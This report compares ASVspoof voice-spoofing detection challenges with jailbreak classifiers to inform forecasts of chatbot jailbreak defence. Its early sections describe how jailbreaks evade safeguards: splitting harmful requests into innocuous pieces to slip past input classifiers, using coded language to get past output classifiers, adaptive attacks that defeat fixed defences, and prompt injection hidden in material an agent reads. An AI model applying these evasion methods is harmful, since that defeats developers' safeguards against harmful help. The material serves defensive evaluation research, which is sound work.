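# Speech anti-spoofing as a guide to forecasting jailbreak defence

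## What are spoofing detectors and jailbreak classifiers?

Speech anti-spoofing is the task of telling a person's live voice from a machine's imitation of it. The imitation may be synthetic speech, another speaker's words converted into the victim's voice, or a recording of the victim. Since 2015, the ASVspoof challenges, a series of public competitions, have measured how well software can do this, mostly on fakes made by methods the competing teams had no examples of. A jailbreak classifier does a similar job for an AI chatbot by screening its exchanges with users and blocking harmful help that the developer wants it to refuse. This report compares the two because spoofing detectors have more than a decade of published tests, while jailbreak classifiers have only a few years.

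### Speaker verification and the attacks on it

Speaker verification software checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A customer records a sample when enrolling. On a later call, the software scores the new speech against that sample, and the caller gets access if the score clears a threshold. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) lists internet and mobile banking as a common use, where a voice replaces a password.

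A voice makes an awkward password, because anyone who talks to the victim can record it. From there an attacker has three main routes. Text-to-speech software turns typed text into speech in the victim's voice. Voice conversion starts from somebody else's speech and changes the voice while keeping the words. Replay needs only a recorder and a loudspeaker. Researchers call all of these spoofing attacks. They also reach the system by different paths, as Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, explain: synthetic and converted speech can go straight into the system as a signal, whereas a replayed recording travels through the air to a microphone and picks up the acoustics of the room. (Human mimics are a fourth possibility. The challenges leave them out, and a detector would have little to work with, since a mimic's speech is entirely natural.)

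Verifiers without extra protection do badly against fake voices. In one experiment that Sahidullah and colleagues review, replay raised the share of impostors a verifier accepted from 1% to 89% for male voices and from 5% to 100% for female ones. In another, synthetic speech raised it from zero to over 70%. Both experiments are old, and the second had only 20 speakers, but the weakness is inherent because verifiers are designed to tell the customer from other people, and a good fake resembles the customer. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, consider the worst case, in which the verifier scores a fake exactly like the real voice. A verifier that rejects only 1% of rightful customers will then accept 99% of the fakes.

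Systems therefore add a second program, the spoofing detector, which the speech literature calls a countermeasure. It scores a recording as genuine or spoofed, regardless of whose voice it is, by picking up traces of the spoofing process, such as artefacts of the synthesis software or the sound of a loudspeaker. The detector can run before, after or alongside the verifier, and in each case the caller gets in only if both programs accept. Both are needed because an impostor speaking in his own voice passes the detector but fails the verifier, while a cloned voice may well pass the verifier, so that only the detector can stop it. Some uses, such as checking a clip on social media, have no verifier.

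### Jailbreaks and where the classifiers sit

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the chatbot to comply anyway. The US standards institute's glossary (NIST, 2025) describes it as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

Many jailbreaks are narrow, and a wording that works for one question fails on the next, but a universal jailbreak can be reused. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, define it as an approach that reliably works on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out detailed, specific answers. They reason that a novice attempting a complicated scientific process needs many answers and cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones, so a jailbreak that works only now and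 then is of limited use to him. Studies use different thresholds, however. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up from the same company, refer to "a majority of target queries", and the score an individual answer needs to pass also varies. Readers therefore need to know how a study defined a universal jailbreak to interpret the number it reports.

Training the model to refuse is one of several defences. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences into six stages, from cleaning the training data to screening the finished answer. Jailbreak classifiers do the screening, and they can be used in four places.

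An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, but it can miss a harmful request that the user has split into harmless-looking pieces. An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it midway, but an answer in coded language may look harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues found both gaps when they tested an earlier system, and they replaced its two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request.

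The fourth place is inside the model. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, and a small classifier called a probe can read them. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) explain that having a second language model read all the text adds cost and delay, whereas a probe reuses work the main model has already done. Their probe, which has about 350,000 trainable parameters, gives a harm score after every token. In one example, the score starts near zero and rises as a harmful request unfolds, triggering an alert at the first token whose score passes the threshold.

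### Two errors and one threshold

Spoofing detectors and jailbreak classifiers both produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for blocking. At any threshold, the software can make two kinds of error. A missed attack is one that it lets through, and a wrongful block is a legitimate recording or request that it rejects. Research papers use other terms for these errors, and equivalent terms can refer to opposite errors in the two fields. ASVspoof papers treat genuine speech as the thing to detect, so they call a missed attack a "false alarm" and a wrongful block a "miss". Jailbreak papers usually treat the attack as the thing to detect, so they call a wrongful block a "false positive".

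A made-up example shows how the two errors trade off. A detector scores ten recordings from 0 to 9, with higher scores for speech that seems more genuine. The five genuine recordings score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3. The five fakes score 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The operator accepts every recording that scores above a threshold.

| Threshold | Wrongful blocks | Missed attacks | Detection cost (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
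| 2.5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| 4.5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.58 |
| 6.5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.76 |

At a threshold of 4.5, both error rates are 20%, so the detector's equal error rate, or EER, is 20%. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the evaluation plan for that year's challenge, gives the same definition in symbols. A lower EER means a better detector. The EER is convenient because it summarises performance in one number without anyone having to agree on a threshold, and the organisers of the 2015 and 2017 challenges ranked entries by it.

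The convenience has a price. Kinnunen and colleagues objected that the EER threshold does not suit telephone banking, where nearly every caller is a real customer and attacks are rare. In 2019 the organisers made EER a secondary measure, behind a cost that rates the detector and a speaker verifier together. For detectors judged on their own, the change came with ASVspoof 5, the fifth challenge. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, the paper on its results, give two reasons: in real use an operator must set the threshold in advance, and the two errors do not matter equally. EER takes account of neither. Its replacement as the main measure is a detection cost function, or DCF:

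DCF = 1.90 × wrongful-block rate + missed-attack rate

The 1.90 comes from assumptions in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the earlier paper describing the challenge data. *ASVspoof 5* assumes that 5% of recordings are fake and that missing a fake counts ten times as much as blocking a genuine speaker. Out of 1,000 recordings, 950 are genuine and 50 are fake. Wrongful blocks therefore add 950 × 1 × the wrongful-block rate to the total, and missed attacks add 50 × 10 × the missed-attack rate. Dividing the total by 500 gives the formula. The wrongful-block rate gets nearly twice the weight of the missed-attack rate because genuine recordings are nineteen times as common as fakes, which outweighs the tenfold penalty for missing a fake.

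In the example, the threshold with the lowest detection cost is 2.5, well away from the EER threshold. That lowest cost, 0.40, is the minDCF, which ASVspoof 5 used to rank stand-alone detectors. Accepting every recording would give a cost of 1.00. The ranking of thresholds depends heavily on the assumed share of fakes. If half of all recordings were fake, the weight on wrongful blocks would drop from 1.90 to 0.10, and 6.5 would become the best of the three thresholds, with a cost of 0.04.

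MinDCF still overstates a detector's performance in one respect, because finding the threshold with the lowest cost requires knowing which recordings were fake. An operator who had chosen 4.5 beforehand would have had a cost of 0.58. ASVspoof 5 therefore also reported the cost at a preset threshold. This works when the scores are log-likelihood ratios, which express how much more probable the recording would be if it were genuine than if it were fake. The preset threshold is then minus the logarithm of 1.90, or about −0.64, so a recording is accepted unless it would be at least 1.9 times as probable if it were fake as if it were genuine. A detector's calibration is how well its scores support a good threshold chosen in advance. A detector can separate fakes from genuine speech very well and still be badly calibrated.

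Chatbot developers usually decide first how many wrongful blocks they can tolerate, then set the threshold to match and count the attacks they catch. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real users' conversations. The rate of wrongful blocks stays near the chosen level only if the harmless prompts used to set the threshold resemble the ones that arrive later. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set one detector to block 5% of curated harmless prompts and found that it blocked between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chatbot it was guarding. They also warn against AUROC, a popular score that averages over all thresholds, because a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks of a particular kind at a strict threshold. This is close to the speech researchers' complaint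 about EER, though the comparison is an inference from the two definitions.

### Known, unseen and adaptive attacks

An error rate also depends on what the attacker could do, and here it is easy to confuse three quite different tests.

The mildest test uses known attacks, whose methods also appear in the detector's training data. The 2015 challenge was partly of this kind. *Spoofing detection under noisy conditions* (2016) describes the challenge data as containing ten types of fake speech, five of which appeared in the training material and all ten in the final evaluation. A good score on the five familiar types shows little more than that the detector has learned its training material.

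The remaining five were unseen attacks, produced by methods absent from the training data, and later challenges relied on such attacks much more. In 2019, 11 of the 13 methods in the evaluation of synthetic and converted speech were new, and in ASVspoof 5 all 16 were. Attackers in ASVspoof 5 also had more help than before, because the organisers trained stand-in detectors that the people contributing fake speech could query and tune their fakes against. Some of the fakes also went through filters designed to fool a detector. But the contributors never got to probe the systems that the competing teams eventually entered, and the attacks were fixed in advance. Sharma and colleagues built a similar test for chatbots, a set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used only techniques left out of the classifiers' augmented training data. Some of those attempts were aimed at classifier-guarded systems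 in general, which is fairly close to tuning fake speech against stand-in detectors.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that an evaluation of a defence is convincing only if it includes strong adaptive attackers. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that had cut the success of a fixed attack to near zero failed to stop the attack in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports similar results for prompt injection, a related problem in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Some defences in its experiments did well against fixed attacks but failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. The size of that gap deserves some caution, because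 the adaptive figure comes from 40 cases selected as vulnerable and the fixed one from 420.

An attack is "unseen" if the detector was not trained on it, and "adaptive" if the attacker can use what they learn about the defence. Good results against unseen attacks do not carry over to adaptive ones. Sharma and colleagues found that an improved version of their classifiers looked stronger than the original on attacks collected against the original, but they caution that this result may not be fully representative because nobody had yet aimed an attack at the new version.

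The ASVspoof challenges are almost entirely tests of the first two kinds, which affects how they can inform a forecast about jailbreaks. They directly measure whether detection still works on unseen attacks. No single challenge can show how fast attackers and defenders adapt to each other, because the organisers fix the attacks before the teams' detectors are tested on them. Evidence about adaptation has to come from comparing challenges several years apart and from separate studies in which someone attacked a particular detector.

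## How did spoofing detectors score in each challenge?

The organisers have run five challenges, in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024, with roughly the same procedure each time. Each team trains a detector on recordings labelled genuine or fake and tunes it on a separate labelled development set. The organisers then release an unlabelled evaluation set, the team submits a score for every recording, and the organisers calculate the error rates. The best EER in a task has ranged from 0.22% to 24.25%, and much of that spread comes from the organisers' choice of evaluation recordings.

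### 2015: synthetic and converted speech

The first challenge used recordings of 106 speakers, made with a good microphone and little background noise. The organisers produced fakes with ten methods, numbered S1 to S10, of which seven used voice conversion and three used speech synthesis. Teams had examples of S1 to S5 for training, but S6 to S10 appeared only in the evaluation set. Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues report that the fakes raised a standard speaker verifier's EER from 2% to between 3% and 44%, depending on the method.

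Sixteen teams entered. Sahidullah and colleagues list results for the five leading teams, all of which did worse on the five unseen attacks than on the five known ones. The winner had an average EER of 0.41% on known attacks and 2.01% on unseen ones. Among these teams, a good score on known attacks did not predict a high final ranking. The winner had the worst known-attack score of the five, while the fourth-placed team had an EER of 0.003% on known attacks and 5.23% on unseen ones.

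Most of the errors behind these averages came from S10, which the organisers made with MaryTTS, an open-source program that uses unit selection. This method picks short pieces of recorded speech to suit the text and joins them together. Many other methods build the sound from scratch with a vocoder, a simplified model of how the voice produces speech. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020), a review of attacks, notes that the unit-selection fakes confused many of the 2015 detectors and that vocoder-based fakes were less of a threat. This is probably because a vocoder leaves traces throughout the recording, whereas unit selection keeps stretches of real speech intact, with faults such as jumps in pitch where the pieces join.

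The unseen-attack figure is a plain average over five attacks, so a team's EER on S10 alone was at most five times as high. The maximum is about 10% for the winner and 27% for the fifth-placed team, assuming no errors on the other four attacks. Sahidullah and colleagues also quote a later detector with an EER of 0.255% on S10 and an average of 0.045% over all ten attacks. The ten rates therefore add up to 0.45 percentage points, and S10 accounts for more than half of that.

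Like S10, S6 to S9 were absent from the training data, but the detectors made far fewer errors on them. Whether an attack was in the training data evidently mattered less than whether it left the kind of trace the detectors had learned to find.

### 2017: replay

The second challenge dropped software-made voices and tested only replayed recordings. The genuine speech came from volunteers around the world who had recorded themselves on phones and tablets. Contributors in four European countries then played it through various loudspeakers and recorded it again in different rooms. The organisers took what they call a "short-cut" by giving these contributors a digital copy of the victim's speech, which a real attacker would have had to record covertly. This made the fakes cleaner than many real ones would be.

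The training set contained three combinations of room, loudspeaker and recorder, the development set had ten, and the evaluation set had 57, so at least 44 of the 57 were new to the teams. Of the 49 teams that entered, the best had an EER of 6.73%, the second 12.34%, and the tenth about 20%.

Experience from 2015 was of limited use for detecting replayed speech. The organisers supplied a baseline, a ready-made detector for teams to beat, which used the sound features that had worked best on the 2015 data. But Sahidullah and colleagues found that detecting replayed speech requires different evidence from detecting synthetic speech. Synthetic speech is detectable mostly from how the spectrum (the mix of frequencies) changes from moment to moment, which synthesis software models poorly. For replayed speech, the spectrum itself is more useful, because the loudspeaker and the extra microphone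 alter it throughout the recording. Better equipment alters it less. *The Attacker's Perspective* points out that no detector working on the sound could catch a replayed recording that was digitally indistinguishable from live speech.

The scoring also changed. In 2015 the organisers calculated a separate EER for each attack and averaged the ten results, which in effect gave each attack its own ideal threshold. An operator cannot do this because nobody knows in advance which attack is coming. From 2017 the organisers pooled all the recordings and calculated a single EER with one threshold. The 2015 and 2017 percentages would therefore not be comparable even if the attacks had been the same.

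### 2019: near-zero error, under controlled conditions

*ASVspoof 2019*, the paper on the challenge data (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019), describes the third challenge as the first to cover synthesis, conversion and replay together. It covered them in two separate tasks, and 62 teams took part.

The organisers produced the synthetic and converted speech with 17 methods, including neural networks whose output listeners could not tell from a real voice. Teams trained their detectors on speech from six of these methods, and the evaluation set contained speech from the other 11 and two of the six. The better of the two baselines had an EER of 8.09%. The winning detector, which combined the scores of seven smaller ones, had an EER of 0.22%. On the main measure, the combined cost for detector and verifier, it scored 0.069. A perfect detector would have scored 0.063 because of the verifier's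 own mistakes.

The runner-up's EER was 1.86%, more than eight times the winner's. The worst attack for each of the five leading teams was A17, a voice-conversion method that alters the original waveform directly. On A17 alone, the winner's cost was 0.44, close to the 0.42 of a perfect detector, while the next four teams' costs ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. A buyer who picked the second-best system would have been seriously vulnerable to an attacker who used A17.

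In another paper titled *ASVspoof 2019*, Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) grouped attacks by how much of each method the training data had covered. Some were identical to training attacks, some shared one component with them, and some were wholly new. The leading detectors did about as well on the wholly new attacks as on the known ones, or better. Their results were erratic on the partly familiar attacks, largely because of A17. The organisers found this pattern surprising, and it does not fit the idea that detectors fail in proportion to an attack's novelty. They suggest that the new methods may have left much the same traces as the old ones.

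In the replay task, the organisers simulated the attacks on a computer, combining 27 acoustic environments with nine ways of recording and replaying the voice. The best EER was 0.39%, against 11.04% for the better baseline. The test also included some real replayed recordings, which did not count towards the ranking. On these, the winning system's EER rose to 30.74%, while the same baseline scored 12.73%, better than any of the five leading entries. Getting very good at detecting simulated replay had made the teams' systems worse than the baseline at detecting real replay. The organisers put the gap between simulated and real replay down mostly to background noise, which the simulation had left out.

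### 2021: telephone lines, real rooms and deepfakes

For the fourth challenge, the organisers released no new training data, so the 54 teams had to train on the 2019 recordings and handle conditions that those recordings did not contain. Results were very different across the three tasks.

The telephone task reused the 13 attack methods from the 2019 evaluation set. The organisers sent both genuine and fake speech over internet calls and an ordinary telephone network, and kept some of it untouched for comparison. Three of the seven transmission conditions appeared only in the final phase. The best EER was 1.32%, against 9.26% for the best baseline. Calls that cut off the higher frequencies were harder, but the leading detectors coped with telephone lines they had never met. (They were not coping with unfamiliar attack methods to the same extent. The organisers forbade training on the 2019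 evaluation recordings, but by 2021 anyone could read how the 13 methods worked.)

The replay task took place in nine real rooms, but the teams had only simulated replay to train on, the same mismatch that had hurt their results in 2019. The best EER was 24.25%, compared with 38.07% for the best baseline. Another baseline had 48.60%, which is little better than chance. The task was harder still because the organisers played recordings of speakers through a high-quality loudspeaker instead of bringing live speakers into the rooms. Even the "genuine" speech had therefore been played through a loudspeaker once, and detectors had to distinguish it from speech that had been played through one twice. The organisers list the use of human talkers as an improvement for future editions.

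The new deepfake task simulated fake speech posted on social media, with no speaker verifier involved. It had more than 100 attack methods and nine compression conditions, such as MP3 files at different quality settings. The best EER was 15.64%, compared with 22.38% for the best baseline.

The teams had expected to do far better. During a six-week progress phase, they could submit scores up to three times a day and see their results on a small part of the test. The best EER on that part fell from 11.6% to 0.10%. In the final phase, each team had one submission, scored on recordings it had received no feedback on. Although 23 of 33 systems had EERs below 10% in the progress phase, none got below 15% in the final phase.

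*ASVspoof 2021*, the first paper on the results, attributes the gap to overfitting, meaning that the teams had fitted their detectors too closely to the progress recordings. With three attempts a day and a public leaderboard, some of that was almost inevitable. But a later analysis, also titled *ASVspoof 2021*, allows a more exact diagnosis. All the progress recordings came from the same collection as the 2019 data. The final phase added genuine and fake speech from two voice-conversion contests, held in 2018 and 2020. The organisers recalculated the EERs with genuine speech from one collection at a time:

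- With genuine speech from the familiar collection, the winning detector had an EER of 0.55% against all the fakes, including the unfamiliar ones.
- With genuine speech from the 2020 contest, its EER against the same fakes was 16.98%.
- With genuine speech from the 2018 contest, it was 23.39%.

So the detector had little difficulty with the new fakes. It failed because it scored genuine speech from an unfamiliar collection as low as fake speech. Tuning to the leaderboard cannot have been the main cause, because the detector's EER was only 0.33% on final-phase recordings when both the genuine and the fake speech came from the familiar collection.

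### ASVspoof 5: a new collection and two sets of rules

The organisers replaced nearly everything for the fifth challenge, held in 2024. Earlier recordings of synthetic speech had drawn on about 100 speakers in studio conditions, while the new ones drew on almost 2,000 people reading audiobooks, each with their own microphone in their own room. The training set contained eight attacks, the development set eight others, and the evaluation set 16 more. Seven of the 16 were adversarial, with a filter meant to fool a detector, a speaker verifier or both. The organisers also trimmed the silence from the start and end of the evaluation recordings because some detectors in 2021 had relied on it.

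All 16 evaluation attacks were unseen, but according to Wang and colleagues' list, seven of them reworked a method from the development set, for example by replacing the component that generates the waveform or by adding an adversarial filter. Teams could use the development set to check and tune their detectors, but the stricter of the two sets of rules did not let them train on it.

Having two sets of rules was new. In the closed condition, teams could train their detectors only on speech that the organisers supplied, as in all earlier challenges. In the open condition, they could also use outside speech and pretrained speech models, provided that these did not overlap with the evaluation data. Wang and colleagues explain that comparing methods is unfair if one team uses a model trained on a vast outside collection and another does not, but that banning such models would make the test artificial,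 because real attackers and defenders use whatever they can get.

Fifty-three teams took part. In the task of detecting fakes without a speaker verifier, the two baselines had EERs of 29.12% and 36.04%, although both designs had done well on earlier ASVspoof data. The best closed entry had an EER of 8.61%, and the best open entry had 2.59%. MaryTTS, the source of S10 nine years earlier, was again among the 16 attacks and was the hardest for closed entries to detect.

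Comparing the same team's results in both conditions gives a better idea of what the pretrained models contributed. The open winner had an EER of 14.33% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one. Another team went from 26.17% to 3.42%. A third entered the open condition without a pretrained model and had 9.18% in both, which ranked second among the closed entries and 26th among the open ones. Some of the gain may have come from other changes teams made between their two entries, but nearly all the strong open entries that came with a description used pretrained models.

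A pretrained speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, first learns a general-purpose description of speech from a huge collection of unlabelled recordings, typically by predicting hidden stretches from the rest. A team then adds a small classifier and trains the two together on the labelled fakes. Wang and colleagues attribute the success of these models to their size and the amount of data used to train them. The 2021 deepfake task suggests a more specific reason, though this is an inference. The closed training set had only 400 speakers, and a detector trained on few real voices is liable to classify an unusual one as fake. A model pretrained on a much wider range of genuine speech should make that mistake less often.

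The gain may be overstated, because the evaluation speech came from the same public source of audiobooks as a popular pretraining collection. The organisers removed speakers who appeared in both and banned models trained on a larger collection that overlapped with the test. That dealt with shared speakers, but the models could still have learned the general sound of volunteers reading audiobooks during pretraining. When four of the five leading open teams later ran their systems on other collections, nearly all the EERs were above 10%.

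The challenge also exposed poor calibration, a weakness that years of EER results had not shown. The open winner had the lowest minDCF, 0.075, but its detection cost at the organisers' preset threshold was 1.00. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the threshold of about −0.64, so an operator who installed it as submitted, with that threshold, would have let every fake through. The third-placed system had a slightly higher minDCF of 0.094 but a cost of only 0.138 at the preset threshold, because its team had calibrated the scores. The fault is easy to repair. When Wang and colleagues converted the winner's probabilities into log-likelihood ratios with a standard formula, its results came close to those of an ideally calibrated version.

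### The results side by side

The table gives the best EER in each task and the best baseline's EER where the organisers' papers report one. The number of teams is for the whole challenge.

| Challenge and task | New to the detector | Teams | Best baseline EER | Best EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, synthetic and converted speech | 5 of 10 attacks | 16 | – | 1.21% (2.01% on unseen attacks) |
| 2017, replay | At least 44 of 57 set-ups | 49 | – | 6.73% |
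| 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 11 of 13 attacks | 62 | 8.09% | 0.22% |
| 2019, simulated replay | Specific rooms and set-ups, in familiar categories | 62 | 11.04% | 0.39% |
| 2021, telephone | 11 of 13 attacks, and all the telephone lines | 54 | 9.26% | 1.32% |
| 2021, replay | Real rooms | 54 | 38.07% | 24.25% |
| 2021, deepfake | Nearly all of 100-plus attacks, and two speech collections | 54 | 22.38% | 15.64% |
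| ASVspoof 5, closed | All 16 attacks | 53 | 29.12% | 8.61% |
| ASVspoof 5, open | All 16 attacks | 53 | – | 2.59% |

The attacks, the recordings and the method of scoring all changed between editions, usually at the same time. There is therefore no way to tell how much of any rise or fall in the last column is due to the detectors, including the fall from 1.21% in 2015 to 0.22% in 2019 and the rise to 8.61% in 2024.

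A detector's score can depend heavily on the test. RawNet2, a neural network that works directly on the sound wave, was a baseline in both 2021 and 2024. In 2021 its EER was 9.50% in the telephone task, 22.38% in the deepfake task and 48.60% in the replay task. In ASVspoof 5, in 2024, it was 36.04%. The organisers trained it separately on the data for each task, but the design was essentially the same. If the four scores had come from four different years, they would have looked like a large change over time.

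The 2019 and 2021 tasks on synthetic speech come closest to a repeated test, because they used the same 13 attack methods and the same training data. The best EER rose from 0.22% in 2019 to 1.32% in 2021. However, the second test added speech sent over telephone lines, and the winning teams built different systems, so the rise doesn't show that detectors got worse.

The measures also changed, first from averaged to pooled EERs and later to cost-based rankings, which gave most teams less reason to minimise the EER. The best result in a large field is also flattering, because the winner is picked after the test. With about 50 to 60 teams instead of 16, the best result would probably look better even if the typical team had not improved. The typical team is often far behind the winner. In the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, the system in the middle of the ranking had an EER of 22.58%, against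 the winner's 8.61%.

Comparisons within an edition are more informative, because the organisers or the teams changed fewer things at once. They are also a reason not to measure difficulty by the share of unseen attacks. The lowest EER in the table comes from a test in which 11 of 13 attack methods were new, while the highest comes from 2021's replay task, which used the oldest and simplest attack of all in new rooms.

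## Why do spoofing detectors fail on unfamiliar speech?

A good result in an ASVspoof challenge shows that a detector works on that challenge's recordings. After ASVspoof 5, the organisers asked the five leading teams in the open condition to run the same detectors on recordings from elsewhere. Four agreed, though the winner was not among them. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings, and Wang and colleagues report these EERs:

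| Test recordings | 2nd-placed detector | 3rd-placed | 4th-placed | 5th-placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| 2021, deepfake | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

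*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller, Czempin and colleagues, 2022) introduced In-the-Wild, a dataset of internet recordings of 58 politicians and celebrities, to test detectors outside the laboratory.

The 2024 detectors used pretrained speech models, yet they did far worse on the fakes from 2015 and 2019 than the winning teams had in those years. The winners' EERs were 1.21% on average in 2015 and 0.22% in 2019. These older fakes should have been the easiest to detect, and they had not changed, so better fakes cannot explain the gap. The earlier winners had trained on speech from the same collection as the test, while the 2024 detectors had done so only in the top row of the table.

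### Why more training data did not always help

Training on several collections at once can help, but adding another collection doesn't always reduce errors. Wang and colleagues tested one detector, a wav2vec 2.0 model with a small classifier on top, on 14 collections. With a single threshold for all 14, its EER was 26.0% after training on the 2015 data, 21.8% after the 2019 data and 15.2% after the ASVspoof 5 data. Adding the 2015 data to the ASVspoof 5 data lowered it to 12.7%, the best result, but adding the 2019 data as well raised it to 14.1%.

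Training on all three sets instead of ASVspoof 5 alone cut the EER from 8.1% to 3.9% on the 2019 test and from 5.2% to 1.8% on the 2021 deepfake test. Both tests draw largely on the same studio recordings as the added training data. But the EER rose on eight of the 14 collections, including from 1.5% to 5.4% on DFADD, a collection of English synthetic speech, from 14.4% to 16.9% on part of a Mandarin challenge, and from 10.6% to 11.7% on ASVspoof 5 itself. The average EER over the 14 collections was 11.7% with either training set.

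*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports that adding ASVspoof 5 data to a training set of 2019 and proprietary recordings improved results on some tests but worsened them on others, including the ASVspoof 5 test, which surprised the team.

Training favours any feature that separates the genuine recordings from the fakes, and each collection has some that are specific to it. Adding a collection therefore gives the detector more examples of fakes, but also teaches it more features that don't help on other recordings. Müller and colleagues took the detector that had done best on In-the-Wild, with an EER of 33.9%, and retrained it with the 2019 evaluation set added to its training data. This added 11 attack methods to the original six, but the EER only fell to 33.1%. They point out that all the 2019 recordings come from one studio collection. Training on more attacks made from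 the same kind of recording did little to improve the detector's performance on speech from the internet.

### Shortcuts in the recordings

Detectors can also learn shortcuts, which are features that separate genuine from fake recordings only because of how the collection was assembled. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found one in the 2019 data, where the genuine recordings tend to begin and end with longer silences than the fakes. Developers of text-to-speech software usually trim the silence from their training recordings, so the software produces little of it.

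To measure how much this revealed, the team trained a small network on only the length of the silence at the start of each recording. Its EER on the 2019 evaluation set was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Full detectors apparently used the same clue. One had an EER of 7.4% on the original evaluation set and 35.3% after the team trimmed the silence from it. When the team trimmed the training recordings too, the same design still had an EER of 27.3%, so a mismatch between training and test recordings can't explain the whole increase.

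Only part of that loss is due to a shortcut. Real silence contains faint noise from the room and the microphone, which synthesis software may not imitate well, so the content of a silence can be legitimate evidence of whether a clip is fake. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) found that the proportion of silence mattered for text-to-speech fakes, while the content of the silence mattered for converted speech. An attacker or an innocent editor can change the length of a silence with any audio program, so a detector that relies on length can miss fakes and block genuine clips.

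Before releasing the ASVspoof 5 data, the organisers checked it for shortcuts that a detector could learn. Wang and colleagues report in their paper on the data that the checks covered peak volume, the silence at each end, total length and overall energy. Some attack methods, for example, always scaled their output to exactly the same peak, which no genuine speaker does. The organisers gave every development and evaluation recording the same peak, trimmed the silences at random points and kept a random passage of four to ten seconds. They left the training set unchanged to encourage teams to build detectors that ignore such clues. A detector that had learned the shortcuts would therefore have lost them in the test. This may account for some of the baselines' poor results, though nobody has measured how much.

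### Traces of particular generators

Even without shortcuts, a detector can learn the marks of particular software and miss fakes that lack them. All eight attack methods in the ASVspoof 5 training set were neural text-to-speech systems that used the same vocoder, HiFi-GAN, to produce the final sound wave, so a detector could do well in training by recognising HiFi-GAN.

The old MaryTTS program, which the challenge labels A19, joins pieces of the victim's own recorded speech and has no vocoder. The two baselines had EERs of 60.0% and 63.8% on it. An EER above 50% is worse than guessing, and here the detectors tended to score the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings. Both baselines had EERs of about 79% on A12, a cruder program of the same type in the development set. A12 picks at random among the recorded sounds that match the text and leaves out any sound the victim's recordings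 lack.

A person would have had little trouble recognising A12 as fake. The organisers could hear the joins, and software that predicts how natural a recording will sound to listeners separated A12 from genuine speech with an EER of 1.8%. As with the MaryTTS fakes of 2015, the detectors had probably learned to find vocoder traces, which spliced speech lacks.

In the open condition, where teams could use pretrained models, A19 went from the hardest attack to one of the easiest. Wang and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the models' training may explain it. They learn to predict a hidden stretch of speech from its surroundings, which requires capturing how one sound normally leads into the next, and A19 breaks that continuity at every join.

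Open entries did worst on A28, a publicly available version of the text-to-speech system YourTTS, with a minDCF of 0.33. Its speech is smooth, and the naturalness software rated it slightly above the genuine recordings. Pretrained models thus removed most of the weakness to spliced speech but left detectors weaker against a very natural fake.

A28 also shows that a method's name is a poor guide to whether a detector will recognise it. The development set contained another version of YourTTS, labelled A14. One baseline, AASIST, had an EER of 1.2% on A14 and 23.2% on A28, even excluding recordings that had gone through a codec. The two versions share a basic design but use different components to represent the speaker's voice. They also differ in training data. Contributors trained A14 on the challenge's own speech, while A28 came already trained on outside speech in three languages.

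*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports a larger drop, with performance deteriorating thirtyfold when the fakes came from synthesis models absent from training. The ratio is large partly because the errors were close to zero at the start, but the study reaches the same diagnosis, that the detectors had mostly memorised patterns specific to the attacks in their training data.

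### Codecs and recording conditions

Phones, apps and websites usually pass speech through codecs, programs that compress sound for sending or storage, before it reaches a detector. Ordinary codecs such as MP3 discard detail, which can include the traces a detector needs. The early challenges gave teams little opportunity to learn about this. *ASVspoof 2021* describes their recordings as relatively free of noise, compression and transmission effects.

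Neural codecs can make genuine speech look fake to a detector. Encodec, the neural codec in ASVspoof 5, uses one neural network to turn speech into a compact code and another to rebuild the sound wave from it. The second network does much the same job as a vocoder, so it can leave the traces that detectors associate with fakes. The challenge's hardest codec conditions were those that used Encodec, alone or after MP3. In the closed condition, the best entry had a minDCF of 0.35 on Encodec recordings and the runner-up had 0.55. Among the better half of open entries, the median minDCF was 0.26 with Encodec and below 0.20 with the other codecs.

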